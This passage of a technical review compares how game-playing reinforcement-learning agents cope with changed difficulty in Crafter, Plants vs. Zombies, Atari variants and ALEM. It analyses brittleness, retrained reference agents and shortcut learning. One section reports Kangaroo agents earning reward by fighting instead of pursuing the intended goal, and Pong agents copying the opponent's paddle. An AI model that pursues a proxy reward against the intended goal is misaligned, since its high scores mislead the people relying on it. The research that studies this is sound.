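| Mix ×4, Default | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Default, Mix ×4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Default, Easy ×2 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
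| Default, Easy ×4 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

Five of the six agents trained on Easy ×2 did at least as well on Default as agents trained on Default itself, although all six scored lower there than on Easy ×2. This is probably because training was short. With more wood and fewer zombies, an agent can practise the later achievements sooner, and those skills still work in the normal game. When Stanić and colleagues trained PPO-CNN and PPO-SPCNN on Default for 20 million steps, their scores rose from 10.3 to 29.1 and from 11.6 to 30.5 respectively. The Default-trained reference scores in the table are therefore far below the best attainable score, and the advantage of training on Easy ×2 might disappear with longer training.

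The opposite happens when agents move to an easier game. OC-SA's score rose from 11.5 on Default to 12.9 on Easy ×4, but OC-SA agents trained on Easy ×4 averaged 18.2 there. This 5.3-point shortfall is the largest in the table. OC-SA is the strongest of the six learners but not the most robust. Its brittleness averages 1.6 over the six rows, compared with 0.9 for PPO-SPCNN, although OC-SA had the higher test score in five of them.

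No agent trained on the Hard variants, so we cannot break down the largest drops, from around 15 to between 3.0 and 4.9, by cause. A random agent scores 1.6 in the normal game, so these scores could not have fallen much further. Nobody tested a Default agent on Hard either, although that is the most natural test for an agent trained on the original game.

The Easy and Hard variants change resources and enemies together, but two of the tests come close to separating their effects. Agents trained on Default met the same trees, coal and cows in Easy ×4 and Mix ×4, but 3 zombies in Easy ×4 and 60 in Mix ×4. For five of the six agents, the two scores differ by 0.4 or less. Twenty times as many zombies therefore made hardly any difference when resources were plentiful, though zombies might matter more when food is scarce. There might also have been fewer zombies than these counts, because most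 of the extra ones would have vanished within about 100 steps if Crafter's usual rule for adding and removing zombies still applied.

For comparison, the same researchers also changed the appearance of trees, cows, zombies and other objects, but not their behaviour. PPO-SPCNN's score fell from 11.8 to 7.7 when it saw only unfamiliar versions. The altered game is no harder for an agent that recognises the objects, so the whole 4.1-point drop is brittleness. That is more than the same agent lost to brittleness in any of the six count changes in the table.

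### Later work on Crafter

Later researchers have mostly reused the agents but not the changed zombie and resource counts. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used LSTM-SPCNN as a baseline on standard Crafter, where it scored 12.1 against 11.7 for the paper's own method. The same paper notes that standard Crafter does not test generalisation to new environments. Hafner's published scoreboard for the game lists a later agent, Curious Replay, at 19.4 after the same million steps, and human experts at 50.5. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) compares agents after ten million frames.

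Much stronger agents now exist. *CrafterDojo* trained two experts for ten billion steps each, and their recorded games last 7,887 steps on average, close to the limit of 10,000. Training agents like these on the Hard variants would supply the missing references and replace the weak ones for Default and Easy.

### Fixed agents and agents that relearn

The 2026 experiment changed only the zombie rule, while CrafterOODnum changed the numbers of five kinds of object. In 2022 each agent was fixed before its test, but in 2026 the agent learned new advice or code at every zombie level. The 2026 scores therefore show how well a method learns when zombies are common. They do not show how an agent that learned in the normal game would cope with twice as many zombies.

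The agents also differed in how far they could adjust during a test. The language model reads the full history of the current game, so it could notice that zombies keep coming and play more carefully, although it has fewer chances to do so while a long function is running. In the 2022 experiment only the two LSTM agents had a memory, and it gave them no clear advantage. LSTM-CNN averaged 9.7 over the eight tests against 9.1 for PPO-CNN, while LSTM-SPCNN and PPO-SPCNN both averaged 10.2. (The paper prints 9.1 for LSTM-SPCNN, which does not match its own eight results.)

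The 2026 researchers could run a real sweep with little more than they already have. They could take a library that SpeedRunner built at the normal zombie frequency, stop updating it, and play the 30 test worlds with twice the zombies. The retrained reference would be the library that SpeedRunner built at double frequency, whose score is already known.

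## Plants vs. Zombies at five difficulty settings

Crafter still lacks this kind of sweep, but one exists for the commercial game Plants vs. Zombies. In *Reinforcement Learning for High-Level Strategic Control in Tower Defense Games*, Bergdahl, Sestini and Gisslén (2024) trained agents at one difficulty and tested them at five. They work at Electronic Arts, which publishes the game, and wanted agents that could test new levels before release.

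### The game and its three players

Zombies enter from the right side of a grid with up to five rows and nine columns and move left. If one reaches the left edge, the player loses. The player stops zombies by placing plants on empty cells, and wins by defeating every zombie in every wave. Plants cost sun tokens, which arrive slowly on their own and faster if the player has planted sunflowers. After placing a plant, the player must wait before placing another of the same kind. Each level offers at most six kinds of plant.

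The game's developers already had a scripted player, which they used to check for crashes and slow performance. It has four strategies: plant something that produces sun, plant something that attacks, plant something that blocks the way, or prepare the ground, for example by putting a lily pad on water so that another plant can go there. At each step the script calculates a priority for each strategy and carries out the highest-priority one. The priority formula is the same on every level.

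Bergdahl and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network, which they trained with PPO. The network picks one of the four strategies or waits, and the script's existing code carries out the chosen strategy. This hybrid has five actions, whereas an agent that placed the plants itself would choose among 270 combinations of plant and cell. For comparison, the researchers also built a player that picks strategies at random. All three players share the same code for carrying out strategies, so they differ only in which strategy they choose and when. The shared code is fairly good by itself, since the random player won 39% of its games across 40 levels.

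The network's 88 inputs include the number of zombies in each row, their average health and the distance to the nearest one. This agent can therefore see when zombies have extra health, unlike a Crafter agent. It gets no direct information about the zombies' types or how much damage they do.

### The test at other difficulties

Each level has a difficulty number, which the game can raise for experienced players. This number affects the composition, strength and health of the enemies in each wave, so the sweep changes all three together. The researchers trained a separate agent for each level at a difficulty of 100K, which they describe as generally high. They describe 200K as almost impossible. Each agent trained for 10,000 games, and they repeated the training with five random seeds.

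For the sweep they took the agents for levels 2, 6, 15 and 24 and tested them at 0, 50K, 100K, 150K and 200K without further training. These are the success rates at 100K, with the standard deviation across the five seeds:

| Level | Script | Random player | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.8% ± 2.4 | 5.4% ± 0.8 | 67.0% ± 9.6 |
| 6 | 85.4% ± 1.4 | 49.0% ± 2.2 | 86.6% ± 11.2 |
| 15 | 41.0% ± 3.2 | 27.6% ± 2.4 | 67.0% ± 13.1 |
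| 24 | 68.6% ± 2.9 | 56.6% ± 11.1 | 73.4% ± 12.8 |

The hybrid clearly outperforms the script on levels 2 and 15. On levels 6 and 24, its lead is much smaller than the variation between its training runs, so the two could be equally good there.

The researchers published the results at the other difficulties as graphs of success rate. They read the graphs as showing that the hybrid wins more often than both other players at every difficulty, and they conclude that it finds better solutions regardless of a level's difficulty.

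Success rate is a better measure for this sweep than return. The agent earns 1.2 points for every zombie it defeats, so a harder wave with more zombies would also offer more reward. Even at 100K, the two measures rank the agents differently on level 24, where the hybrid won more often than the script but had a slightly lower average return.

The hybrid's lead is informative because it was the only player trained at 100K and could have learned a timing that works only against zombies of that strength. The researchers report that it did not fall behind the script on any of the four levels when the zombies became weaker or stronger.

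### A higher curve and a flatter curve

Bergdahl and colleagues also call the hybrid more robust, which is a different claim. A player can win more often than another at every difficulty and still lose more when the difficulty rises. One way to check is to calculate how much of its original success rate each player keeps:

share kept at difficulty d = success rate at d / success rate at 100K

Suppose that on level 2 the hybrid's success rate falls from 67.0% to 40% at a difficulty of 150K, while the script's falls from 45.8% to 30%. (The two figures for 150K are invented.) The hybrid still leads by 10 points, but it has kept 60% of its original success rate, compared with 66% for the script. Its curve is therefore higher but less flat than the script's.

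The scores at 100K determine how big a lead the hybrid needs. To keep the same share as the script, it must stay ahead by the same ratio as at 100K:

| Level | Hybrid's score divided by script's at 100K | Score the hybrid needs if the script falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 29.3% |
| 6 | 1.01 | 20.3% |
| 15 | 1.63 | 32.7% |
| 24 | 1.07 | 21.4% |

On levels 6 and 24, almost any lead for the hybrid at a higher difficulty would also mean it had lost a smaller share of its performance than the script, although the shares on those levels are uncertain because the training runs varied so much. On levels 2 and 15, the hybrid could lead by several points and still have lost a larger share. The paper reports that the hybrid leads but doesn't calculate the shares, so its evidence supports the claim that the hybrid plays better at each difficulty but doesn't establish whether rising difficulty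 hurts it less.

Shares have problems too. If the hybrid fell from 67% to 47% and the script from 46% to 30%, the hybrid would lose more points but keep a larger share, so either player could be called more robust. Shares also mislead when success rates are near 0% or 100%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the script's can rise to 2.4 times its value at 100K when level 15 becomes easier, but the hybrid's only to 1.5 times. This ceiling effect could make the hybrid's curve look flatter at the easier settings just because the hybrid started closer to 100%. At 200K a floor effect is likely, since all players may score close to zero.

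The researchers did not retrain agents at any of the new difficulties for comparison, so they could not tell how much of each drop was unavoidable. Doing so at 200K alone would have taken 20 training runs of about five hours each (five seeds at each of four levels). The main experiment took 200 such runs.

Bergdahl and colleagues picked these four levels because all the players did reasonably well on them at 100K, although the random player won only 5.4% of its games on level 2. This makes sense for a sweep, because on five of the 40 levels no player ever won and on two others all three always won, so a change in difficulty might not have shown up there. But the hybrid was also ahead on all four chosen levels. On level 40 the script won 79.0% of its games and the hybrid 65.6%, and a sweep there could have shown whether the hybrid catches up as the zombies get stronger. On level 26 the hybrid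 won every game and the script none, so a sweep there would have been a good test of whether a strategy that always wins at 100K still works at 150K.

### Stronger zombies and unfamiliar levels

The same paper also tested whether one agent could learn to play many levels. The researchers trained agents on 5, 10 or 20 randomly chosen levels, again for 10,000 games in total and at a difficulty of 100K, and tested them on all 40. The second column below is based on the assumption that the agents practised each of their levels equally often.

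| Player | Training games per level | All 40 levels | Level 2 | Level 6 | Level 15 | Level 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, one agent per level | 10,000 | 57.1% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 67.0% | 73.4% |
| Hybrid, 5 levels | 2,000 | 43.9% | 56.4% | 75.6% | 20.6% | 70.4% |
| Hybrid, 10 levels | 1,000 | 42.9% | 43.6% | 56.4% | 33.6% | 58.0% |
| Hybrid, 20 levels | 500 | 42.2% | 32.2% | 88.6% | 30.0% | 59.2% |
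| Script | none | 48.0% | 45.8% | 85.4% | 41.0% | 68.6% |
| Random player | none | 39.3% | 5.4% | 49.0% | 27.6% | 56.6% |

The agents trained on several levels did worse on average than the script and only a little better than the random player. On level 15, those trained on 5 levels did worse than the random player. The averages may overstate the agents' ability, because the 40 test levels include the ones they trained on, which make up half the test for the agents trained on 20 levels.

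Here the paper has a specialist agent for every level, which serves as a retrained reference. The agents trained on several levels fall 13 to 15 points short of the specialists. No similar calculation is possible for the change in difficulty.

Bergdahl and colleagues suggest that each level is a puzzle whose solution does not carry over to others. This explanation fits the game. Making a level's zombies stronger doesn't change the grid or the available plants, so a good planting order may still work, with less room for error. A new level can have different plants, or water in place of grass, so the old order may be wrong from the first move.

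Too little practice could also explain part of the result. On the four levels in the sweep, the specialists needed roughly 400 to 1,500 games to overtake the script. An agent that divides 10,000 games among 20 levels plays about 500 on each. Training it for 200,000 games would show whether the levels have nothing in common.

The two results also come from different agents. The specialists faced stronger zombies only on familiar levels, and the agents trained on several levels were tested only at their training difficulty. In these experiments, the training method produced agents that kept their lead over the script when the zombies changed, but not agents that could beat the script across levels.

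### Trained agents after a change in game balance

A flat curve is not always desirable when testing a game. If an agent wins equally often at every difficulty, a designer can't use its results to tell when a level has become too hard. Gutiérrez-Sánchez, Gómez-Martín and colleagues encountered this problem in *Reinforcement Learning Methods to Evaluate the Impact of AI Changes* (2021), which used a small stealth game where the player must get past armed guards. They trained one agent entirely by reinforcement learning and another that followed a script until a guard came into view. Then they made the guards patrol 40% faster, see further or fire twice as often, one change at a time.

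In a level with little room to dodge, human testers found that all three changes made play noticeably harder. The fully trained agent was skilled enough that neither its remaining health nor its completion time changed significantly. Each change had a significant effect on the less skilled hybrid.

In another level, which had places to hide, faster guards raised the hybrid's final health from 6.4 to 8.8 out of 10 points but lowered the fully trained agent's from 9.8 to 8.7. The hybrid waited for the guard to move away, which now happened sooner, while the fully trained agent rushed through and relied on dodging. Human testers who used the hiding places also found the level easier with faster guards. Raising what looks like a difficulty parameter can therefore make a game easier for one policy and harder for another.

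More recent work tests agents on real game updates. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Slay the Spire 2, a card game whose developers regularly change the strength of cards, items and monsters. When one update arrived, the agents were winning roughly 40% to 60% of their games. Without retraining, their win rates fell by up to 10 percentage points. For one character, the Ironclad, restoring a single weakened card recovered all 10 points. The researchers could identify that card because they could undo each change separately, which isn't possible when a single number sets the difficulty.

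Wang and colleagues also continued the training, which the Plants vs. Zombies study did not. After the first update, their agents returned to their old level within three to five hours. This suggests that most of the loss came from brittleness and that the game had not become much harder. However, the agents were still improving at the time, so some of the recovery may be ordinary progress.

The next update changed 40 cards belonging to another character, the Fool, whose win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained 10 of the 34 lost percentage points, so at least those 10 were avoidable. The other 24 could reflect a harder game or unfinished learning, and the slow recovery makes it difficult to tell which.

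Other recent research on game testing has different aims. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) describes agents that look for varied ways to score in the hockey game NHL 26, so that developers can find exploits. In *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026), Mukai, Kato and colleagues test a game's balance rather than an agent's robustness. Their method searches for the settings at which a player's win rate crosses a chosen limit, such as 60%. It plays a few matches at each candidate setting and many more at the most promising one, and takes smaller steps as the search goes on.

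Researchers could apply the same idea to Plants vs. Zombies by searching for the difficulty at which each player wins half its games, instead of comparing success rates at five widely spaced difficulties. If the script reached that point at 95K and the hybrid at 120K on level 2, the 25K difference would measure the hybrid's advantage by the zombies it can handle, and researchers would not have to choose between points and shares.

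## Atari games with enemies slowed, changed or removed

An agent may score lower in a harder setting simply because the game is harder. Making the game easier avoids much of this problem. If people do as well or better in the easier version and the agent does worse, greater difficulty cannot be the cause.

### The argument from simplification

The identity for splitting a drop in score can be rearranged to give brittleness:

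brittleness = [J(π, **1**) − J(π, m)] + [J\*(m) − J\*(**1**)]

The first bracket is the drop that a sweep measures. The second is the change in the best attainable score, which is zero or positive if the new setting is no harder. In that case, researchers can tell without training a reference agent that brittleness is at least as large as the drop. If halving the number of zombies lowered an agent's average from 18 points to 9, brittleness would be at least 9 points.

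Earlier work on Atari mostly tested agents on harder versions of the games. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used the modes and difficulty switches built into the original games. An agent trained on the default version of Freeway scored 15.8 on a version where some cars changed speed, while an agent trained on that version scored 29.9. Many of their other versions added obstacles or hid objects, so lower scores on those could partly reflect a harder game.

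In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to the games that people would find easy, to test whether agents had learned the right strategy at all. Researchers also make fights easier for another reason, to find out which skill an agent lacks.

### Editing a game's memory

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so HackAtari, the tool that Blüml and colleagues used, overwrites numbers in the console's memory while the game runs. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Memory cells 33 to 43 control the cars' movement, and writing the same number into all of them makes every car travel at the same speed.

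Finding the right cell can take some investigation. Pong, a simple table tennis game, stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game replaces the value at the next step.

Three of the variants act like multipliers set to zero. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her baby while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. NoDanger removes the monkeys and coconuts, like a spawn rate of zero. StoppedCars sets the speed of every car in Freeway to zero and moves some cars to fixed positions so that the chicken can cross safely. LazyEnemy sets the speed of the Pong opponent to zero, but only while the ball is travelling towards the agent. These variants test only the zero end of a possible sweep.

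### How agents and people scored

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from screen pixels: PPO, IMPALA, DQN and three of DQN's descendants (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN). Each agent trained on 200 million frames of one unmodified game and was then tested zero-shot, with no training on the variants. The tests covered 17 games with one to four variants each, about 30 in all. Each agent played 30 episodes of every version, ten for each of three random seeds. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad episodes.

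For comparison, 128 people recruited online each played one of 15 games. After practising the original for 10 to 15 minutes, they played it for another 15 minutes and then played one variant for 15 minutes. The table covers five variants that change the gameplay, giving scores in the original game first and then in the variant.

| Variant | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
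| Freeway, all cars stopped | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | 5 → −13 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 123,623 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Frostbite, ice floes aligned and still | 5,165 → 22 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |

People scored higher on the variants of 13 of the 15 games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changes the maze. IMPALA was the most robust of the six algorithms, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

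To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of an agent that acts at random. The performance change is:

change = [(agent − random in the variant) − (agent − random in the original)] / |agent − random in the original|

A random agent scores −20.6 in both versions of Pong. PPO scores 38.6 points above random in the original and 5.6 above it with the lazy opponent, so its margin over random falls by 85%. IMPALA's margin falls by 10%. People's margin rises by 55%, from 5.4 points to 8.4.

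These percentages exaggerate the contrast between people and agents. Pong scores cannot exceed 21, so PPO could have improved by at most 8%, while the people were beginners with plenty of room to improve. The people also always played the variant last, when they had the most practice. And for Freeway at least, they read instructions describing the change, while the agents got no such information.

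The case that people adapt better is therefore weaker than the percentages suggest. But the argument from simplification requires only evidence that the variants are no harder, and for some games that evidence comes from the rules. In the Freeway variant, every car is stopped clear of the chicken's path, so the player just has to keep moving up. In the Pong variant, the opponent has less time to get into position, which suggests that the game is no harder. The human scores for Pong would not be enough on their own. Their 95% confidence intervals run from −18 to −10 in the original and from −17 to −6 in the variant, so the apparent improvement could be chance.

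### When removing enemies removes points

The argument is less straightforward for Kangaroo and Seaquest, because the agent can earn points by punching monkeys or shooting submarines and sharks. As with Crafter's zombies, removing these enemies also removes a source of reward, so part of the drop may be unavoidable.

If we treat human scores as attainable, at least 2,431 of the 13,525 points PPO lost in Kangaroo without dangers were avoidable, because people averaged 2,431 and PPO scored 0. In the earlier study by Delfosse and colleagues, people averaged 12,200 in the same variant, which would make about 90% of the loss avoidable. In Seaquest, people scored 12,192 without any enemies to shoot, probably by rescuing divers.

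In Kangaroo, the agents fight enemies instead of rescuing the baby. Blüml and colleagues consider this strategy misaligned, although fighting was an effective way to earn reward. The test shows that the agents never learned to reach the baby reliably, though most people would assume from their high scores that they had.

Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO agents on the variants, to serve as references. They trained these agents for 10 million frames, a twentieth as many as in the 2025 study.

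| Variant | Original agent, original game | Original agent, variant | Retrained agent, variant | Estimated brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | 30.7 |
| Freeway, equal car speeds | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 8.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 1,772 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 685 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

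In Pong, the estimated brittleness is slightly more than the agent's 28.6-point drop in score, as expected from the argument from simplification. In Space Invaders, the estimated brittleness is three times the drop. The original agent lost only 228 points when the shields were removed, but a retrained agent scored much higher than the original did with or without them.

The estimate for Kangaroo is wrong, because it implies that nobody can score once the monkeys and coconuts are removed, yet people averaged 12,200. A random agent scores 0 in this variant, so a new agent probably never finds a reward to learn from. A game that is easier for people can therefore be harder to learn by trial and error, and in that case comparing an agent with one retrained on the variant reveals none of the first agent's brittleness.

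### The Pong shortcut

The drop in Pong has a more specific explanation. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents use the opponent's paddle to position their own.

The game moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so the paddle is nearly always close to the ball's height. An agent can therefore return the ball by following the ball itself or by copying the height of the opponent's paddle. Both methods earn about the same reward in training, so the agent has no incentive to follow the ball. The paddle is also much larger than the ball on the screen, which may make it the easier cue to learn.

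Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opponent hits the ball at a height of 80 pixels and the ball reaches the agent's side at 140. In the original game, the opponent follows the ball to about 140, so an agent that copies the height of the opponent's paddle ends up in the right place. In LazyEnemy, the opponent stays at 80, so the agent copies that height and misses the ball by 60 pixels. It would still return a ball that arrived near 80.

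This is a shortcut because the opponent's paddle predicts the ball's height only as long as the opponent follows the ball. Delfosse and colleagues also made the opponent invisible without changing how it played, and the agent again failed to catch the ball. Importance maps, the usual way of checking what an agent looks at, would not have revealed the problem. They highlight the parts of the image that most affect a decision. Here they marked the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible but does not show how the agent uses each of them.

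The researchers found the shortcut with a more transparent agent, a SCoBot. It starts from a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and selects an action with a decision tree that people can read. The researchers could then delete the opponent's position from the distances available to the agent, which forced it to rely on the ball and solved the problem.

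### Wrong strategy or unfamiliar screen

An agent with a sound strategy may still score badly in an altered game, because neural networks can behave erratically on images unlike their training data. When Blüml and colleagues turned the player's boxer red in Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1, though the fight was the same. A large drop in score in a gameplay variant therefore does not prove that the agent had learned a shortcut.

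LazyEnemy has no new colours or shapes, but it does create combinations of positions that the agent rarely saw in training, such as the ball close to the agent's side with the opponent's paddle at a very different height. The repaired SCoBot does not show whether the misleading cue or the unfamiliar combination causes the failure, because deleting the opponent's position removed both. A more direct test would record where an agent moves when the ball and the opponent's paddle are far apart. An agent using the shortcut should move towards the paddle's height, while an agent that fails because the combination is unfamiliar should show no such pattern.

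One type of object-based agent sees the image with everything except the objects blacked out. In Pong with the lazy opponent, its score fell from 18 to 12, while PPO's fell from 18 to −15. The object-based agent could still see both paddles, so the shortcut was available but had much less effect. IMPALA, which sees the ordinary screen, lost only 3 points. Evidently, unfamiliar positions do not make every agent play badly, and the effect depends a good deal on what the agent has learned.

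Across all the variants, SCoBots had the smallest drop in performance, at about 20%. Part of that advantage comes from the colour changes, which hardly affect agents that work from lists of objects. The object-based agents still did much worse in most of the gameplay variants, and every one of them scored 0 in Kangaroo without dangers. An unfamiliar arrangement of objects could explain those losses, but unfamiliar pixels cannot.

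Sorting an agent's input by object can even create new problems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tested agents on Amidar, a maze game, after changing how its characters looked. One agent received a separate image layer for each type of object. Its score stayed at about 526 when the player became a paint roller, while the score of an agent given ordinary images fell from 565 to 150. But when the enemies became pigs, the agent with separate layers fell to 108, while the agent with ordinary images scored 555. The pigs may have appeared in a different layer from the usual enemies, so that the agent no longer treated them as the same threat.

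Freeway suggests that agents may also score very low because they get stuck waiting. An agent sees the last four frames, and when all the cars are still, those frames stop changing once the chicken stops. An agent that decides to wait will therefore usually make the same decision at the next step, and may wait until time runs out. In the original game, which is harder, the moving cars change the picture, so a bad decision to wait may delay the agent only briefly.

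Whether an agent copes with stopped cars seems to depend on where the cars stop. In another variant, which judging by its name stops them at the edge of the road, PPO scored 39 instead of the 8 it scored in the main StoppedCars variant, and C51 scored 34 instead of 0. IMPALA did worse, scoring 11 instead of 35. Of two agents that both worked from lists of object properties, one rose from 30 to 41 in the main variant and the other fell from 31 to 0.

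### Rewriting the games in JAXtari

HackAtari can change only what the console keeps in memory, so most of its gameplay variants switch something off or hold it still. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games in JAX, a programming library that can run thousands of copies of a game on one graphics processor. This lets researchers edit the rules directly by changing an enemy's speed before the game starts, moving an object after any step, or combining several changes. They can also move the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the original game does not keep in memory.

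The new versions of the games make ordinary multipliers possible. Their ready-made modifications include doubled enemy speed in the shooting game Beam Rider and three game speeds in Atlantis. The new versions are not exact copies of the originals and may differ slightly in timing or collisions, but PPO learned at a similar rate in both versions of the 15 games tested.

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on those 15 games for 10 million steps, with three random seeds, and then tested the agents zero-shot on the modifications. Scores fell on most modifications, including some that simplified the game or changed only its appearance, and rarely improved. This extends the HackAtari result to a wider set of changes, but the study had no human players, so the researchers relied on their own judgement about which modifications made a game easier. They warn that some modifications change the goal,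 the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommend reporting results for the different kinds of modification separately.

Each of these agents learned one game from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about general-purpose AI models, which bring knowledge from elsewhere to a game. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to test whether that knowledge helps when the rules change.

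The speed of the new versions also makes retrained references much faster to produce. PPO takes an average of 32 minutes to train for 100 million steps from pixels on one graphics processor. Testing five values of one parameter in each of the 15 games, with three agents trained at each value, would take 225 training runs, or about 120 hours. In Pong, researchers could slow the opponent in stages and see how far its paddle must lag behind the ball before an agent starts to miss.

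## ALEM and Dark Souls: telling a missing skill from a hard setting

The Atari variants simplified games to check whether successful agents had learned the right strategy. An easier game can also help explain why an agent fails. The agent may lack a skill the task requires, or it may play sensibly but have too little margin for error because enemies hit too hard or food runs out too fast. Extra health should help in the second case but not the first. Two sets of experiments from 2026, on ALEM and Dark Souls, give some idea of how reliable this reasoning is.

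### What alpha changes in ALEM

ALEM, released in June 2026, extends the three-player version of Craftax from *Multi-Agent Craftax* by Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025). In it, a forager provides food and water, a miner gathers stone and ore, and a warrior fights. The players can trade and revive one another. ALEM adds tasks that need more than one player. In a synchronous task, two or three players must act on the same target in the same step. In a handover, one player starts a job and another must finish it within a short time.

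A single number, alpha (α), sets the difficulty. As it rises, more tasks need all three players, players have less time for handovers, and a player working alone fails more often at tasks that permit solo attempts. A specialist always succeeds at jobs in its role, while other players succeed at them with probability 1 − α. The map and the number of team tasks stay the same.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
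|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Non-specialist's chance of success | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Average attempts per success | 1.4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Optional multiplier for monster health | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Optional multiplier for starting resources | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The last two rows apply only if the researcher turns on a separate option, which was off in the main benchmark. The health multiplier would not change fights much anyway. If ALEM's zombies have as much health as Craftax's, a player who deals 2 damage per hit would need an extra hit only on Hard.

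Alpha still affects survival with the option off, because drinking water and eating animals are the forager's jobs. The miner and the warrior lose a point of water about every 25 steps. If each failed attempt takes one step, replacing that point takes them about 6% of their time on Easy and 40% on Hard, not counting the walk to the water. They can avoid this by asking the forager for water, so even survival depends more on teamwork on Hard.

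### Scores on Easy, Medium and Hard

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* tested 13 language models that had no training on the game. Each model controlled all three players on its team. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward of 376 points per player, with 217 for ordinary play and 159 for coordination.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning for a billion steps. They also wrote a script that has access to the whole map, controls all three players and can simulate its next step before taking it. Three of the researchers also played one game on Easy and one on Hard.

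| Player | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best language model | 18.1% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Trained agents | 21.4% | 19.9% | 15.3% |
| Script with full information | 31.1% | 28.3% | 11.4% |
| Three people, one game per setting | 26.6% | not played | 22.1% |

The drop in score alone is a misleading measure of robustness here, because it would rank the language models as the most robust players and the script as the least.

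### The language models' floor effect

An agent's score is the sum of what it earns from each achievement. If pᵢ(α) is the chance of unlocking achievement i, and wᵢ is its reward, then, leaving aside the small rewards for health:

score = w₁p₁(α) + w₂p₂(α) + … + wₙpₙ(α)

Raising α can reduce a term by no more than the agent was earning from it, so an agent that never builds a shelter with its teammates loses nothing when shelters become harder to build.

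Suppose one agent earns 23 points on Easy, 20 from basic achievements and 3 from advanced ones, and another earns 80, 30 from basic achievements and 50 from advanced ones. The totals correspond to the language models' average and the trained agents' score, but the division between basic and advanced is invented. Suppose also that on Hard both agents earn the same basic reward but 40% less advanced reward. The first loses 1.2 points, or 0.3% of the maximum, and the second loses 20 points, or 5.3%. The first agent's line looks flat even though both agents are equally sensitive to the change.

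The results by achievement tier fit this explanation. Most of the language models rarely got past the basic tier at any setting. The trained agents and Gemini reached the intermediate and advanced tiers, but earned less there as α rose. Many of the weaker models also survived for a long time while achieving little, so turning on the monster-health multiplier might not have changed their scores much either.

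Gains and losses also cancel out in the average. The three models that scored highest on Easy all did worse on Hard. Gemini fell by 2.7 points, GPT-5.4 by 2.5 and Gemma-4-31B by 1.2. The other ten gained 0.75 points on average. Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since each score comes from only 10 or 20 games. One exception is Qwen3.6-35B, which rose from 3.5% to 7.3%, with confidence intervals that do not overlap. A floor effect, which can explain why a score doesn't fall, cannot explain this increase.

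### Trained agents at each setting

The trained agents' decline from 21.4% to 15.3% is not brittleness either, because no agent in the table had to cope with an unfamiliar setting. The researchers trained separate agents for Easy, Medium and Hard, as the published collection, alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, shows. It contains 120 agents, one for each combination of four algorithms, three difficulties, two training budgets and five random seeds.

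These scores are better understood as retrained references, and they are imperfect because they depend on how long the agents trained. After 100 million steps, the agents' coordination score was 20.0% on Easy and 5.6% on Hard, a gap of 14.4 points. After a billion steps the gap had shrunk to 4.4 points, so much of the early difference came from slower learning on Hard. When the researchers trained one algorithm for three billion steps on Hard, its total score reached 18% and was still rising.

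Ordinary play accounts for about 70% of the billion-step agents' total decline, even though α is meant to control coordination. A likely reason is the extra failures at drinking, eating and crafting outside an agent's role.

The script is different because it follows the same rules at every setting. It scored 19.7 points lower on Hard than on Easy. People outscored it by 10.7 points on Hard, so if their single game was typical, a better player than the script could score at least that much more. The script also had the highest score on Easy, so it could lose more points than any other player.

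A proper sweep would now be cheap. Researchers could test the Easy agents on Hard and use the Hard agents as the retrained reference.

### Agents against Dark Souls bosses

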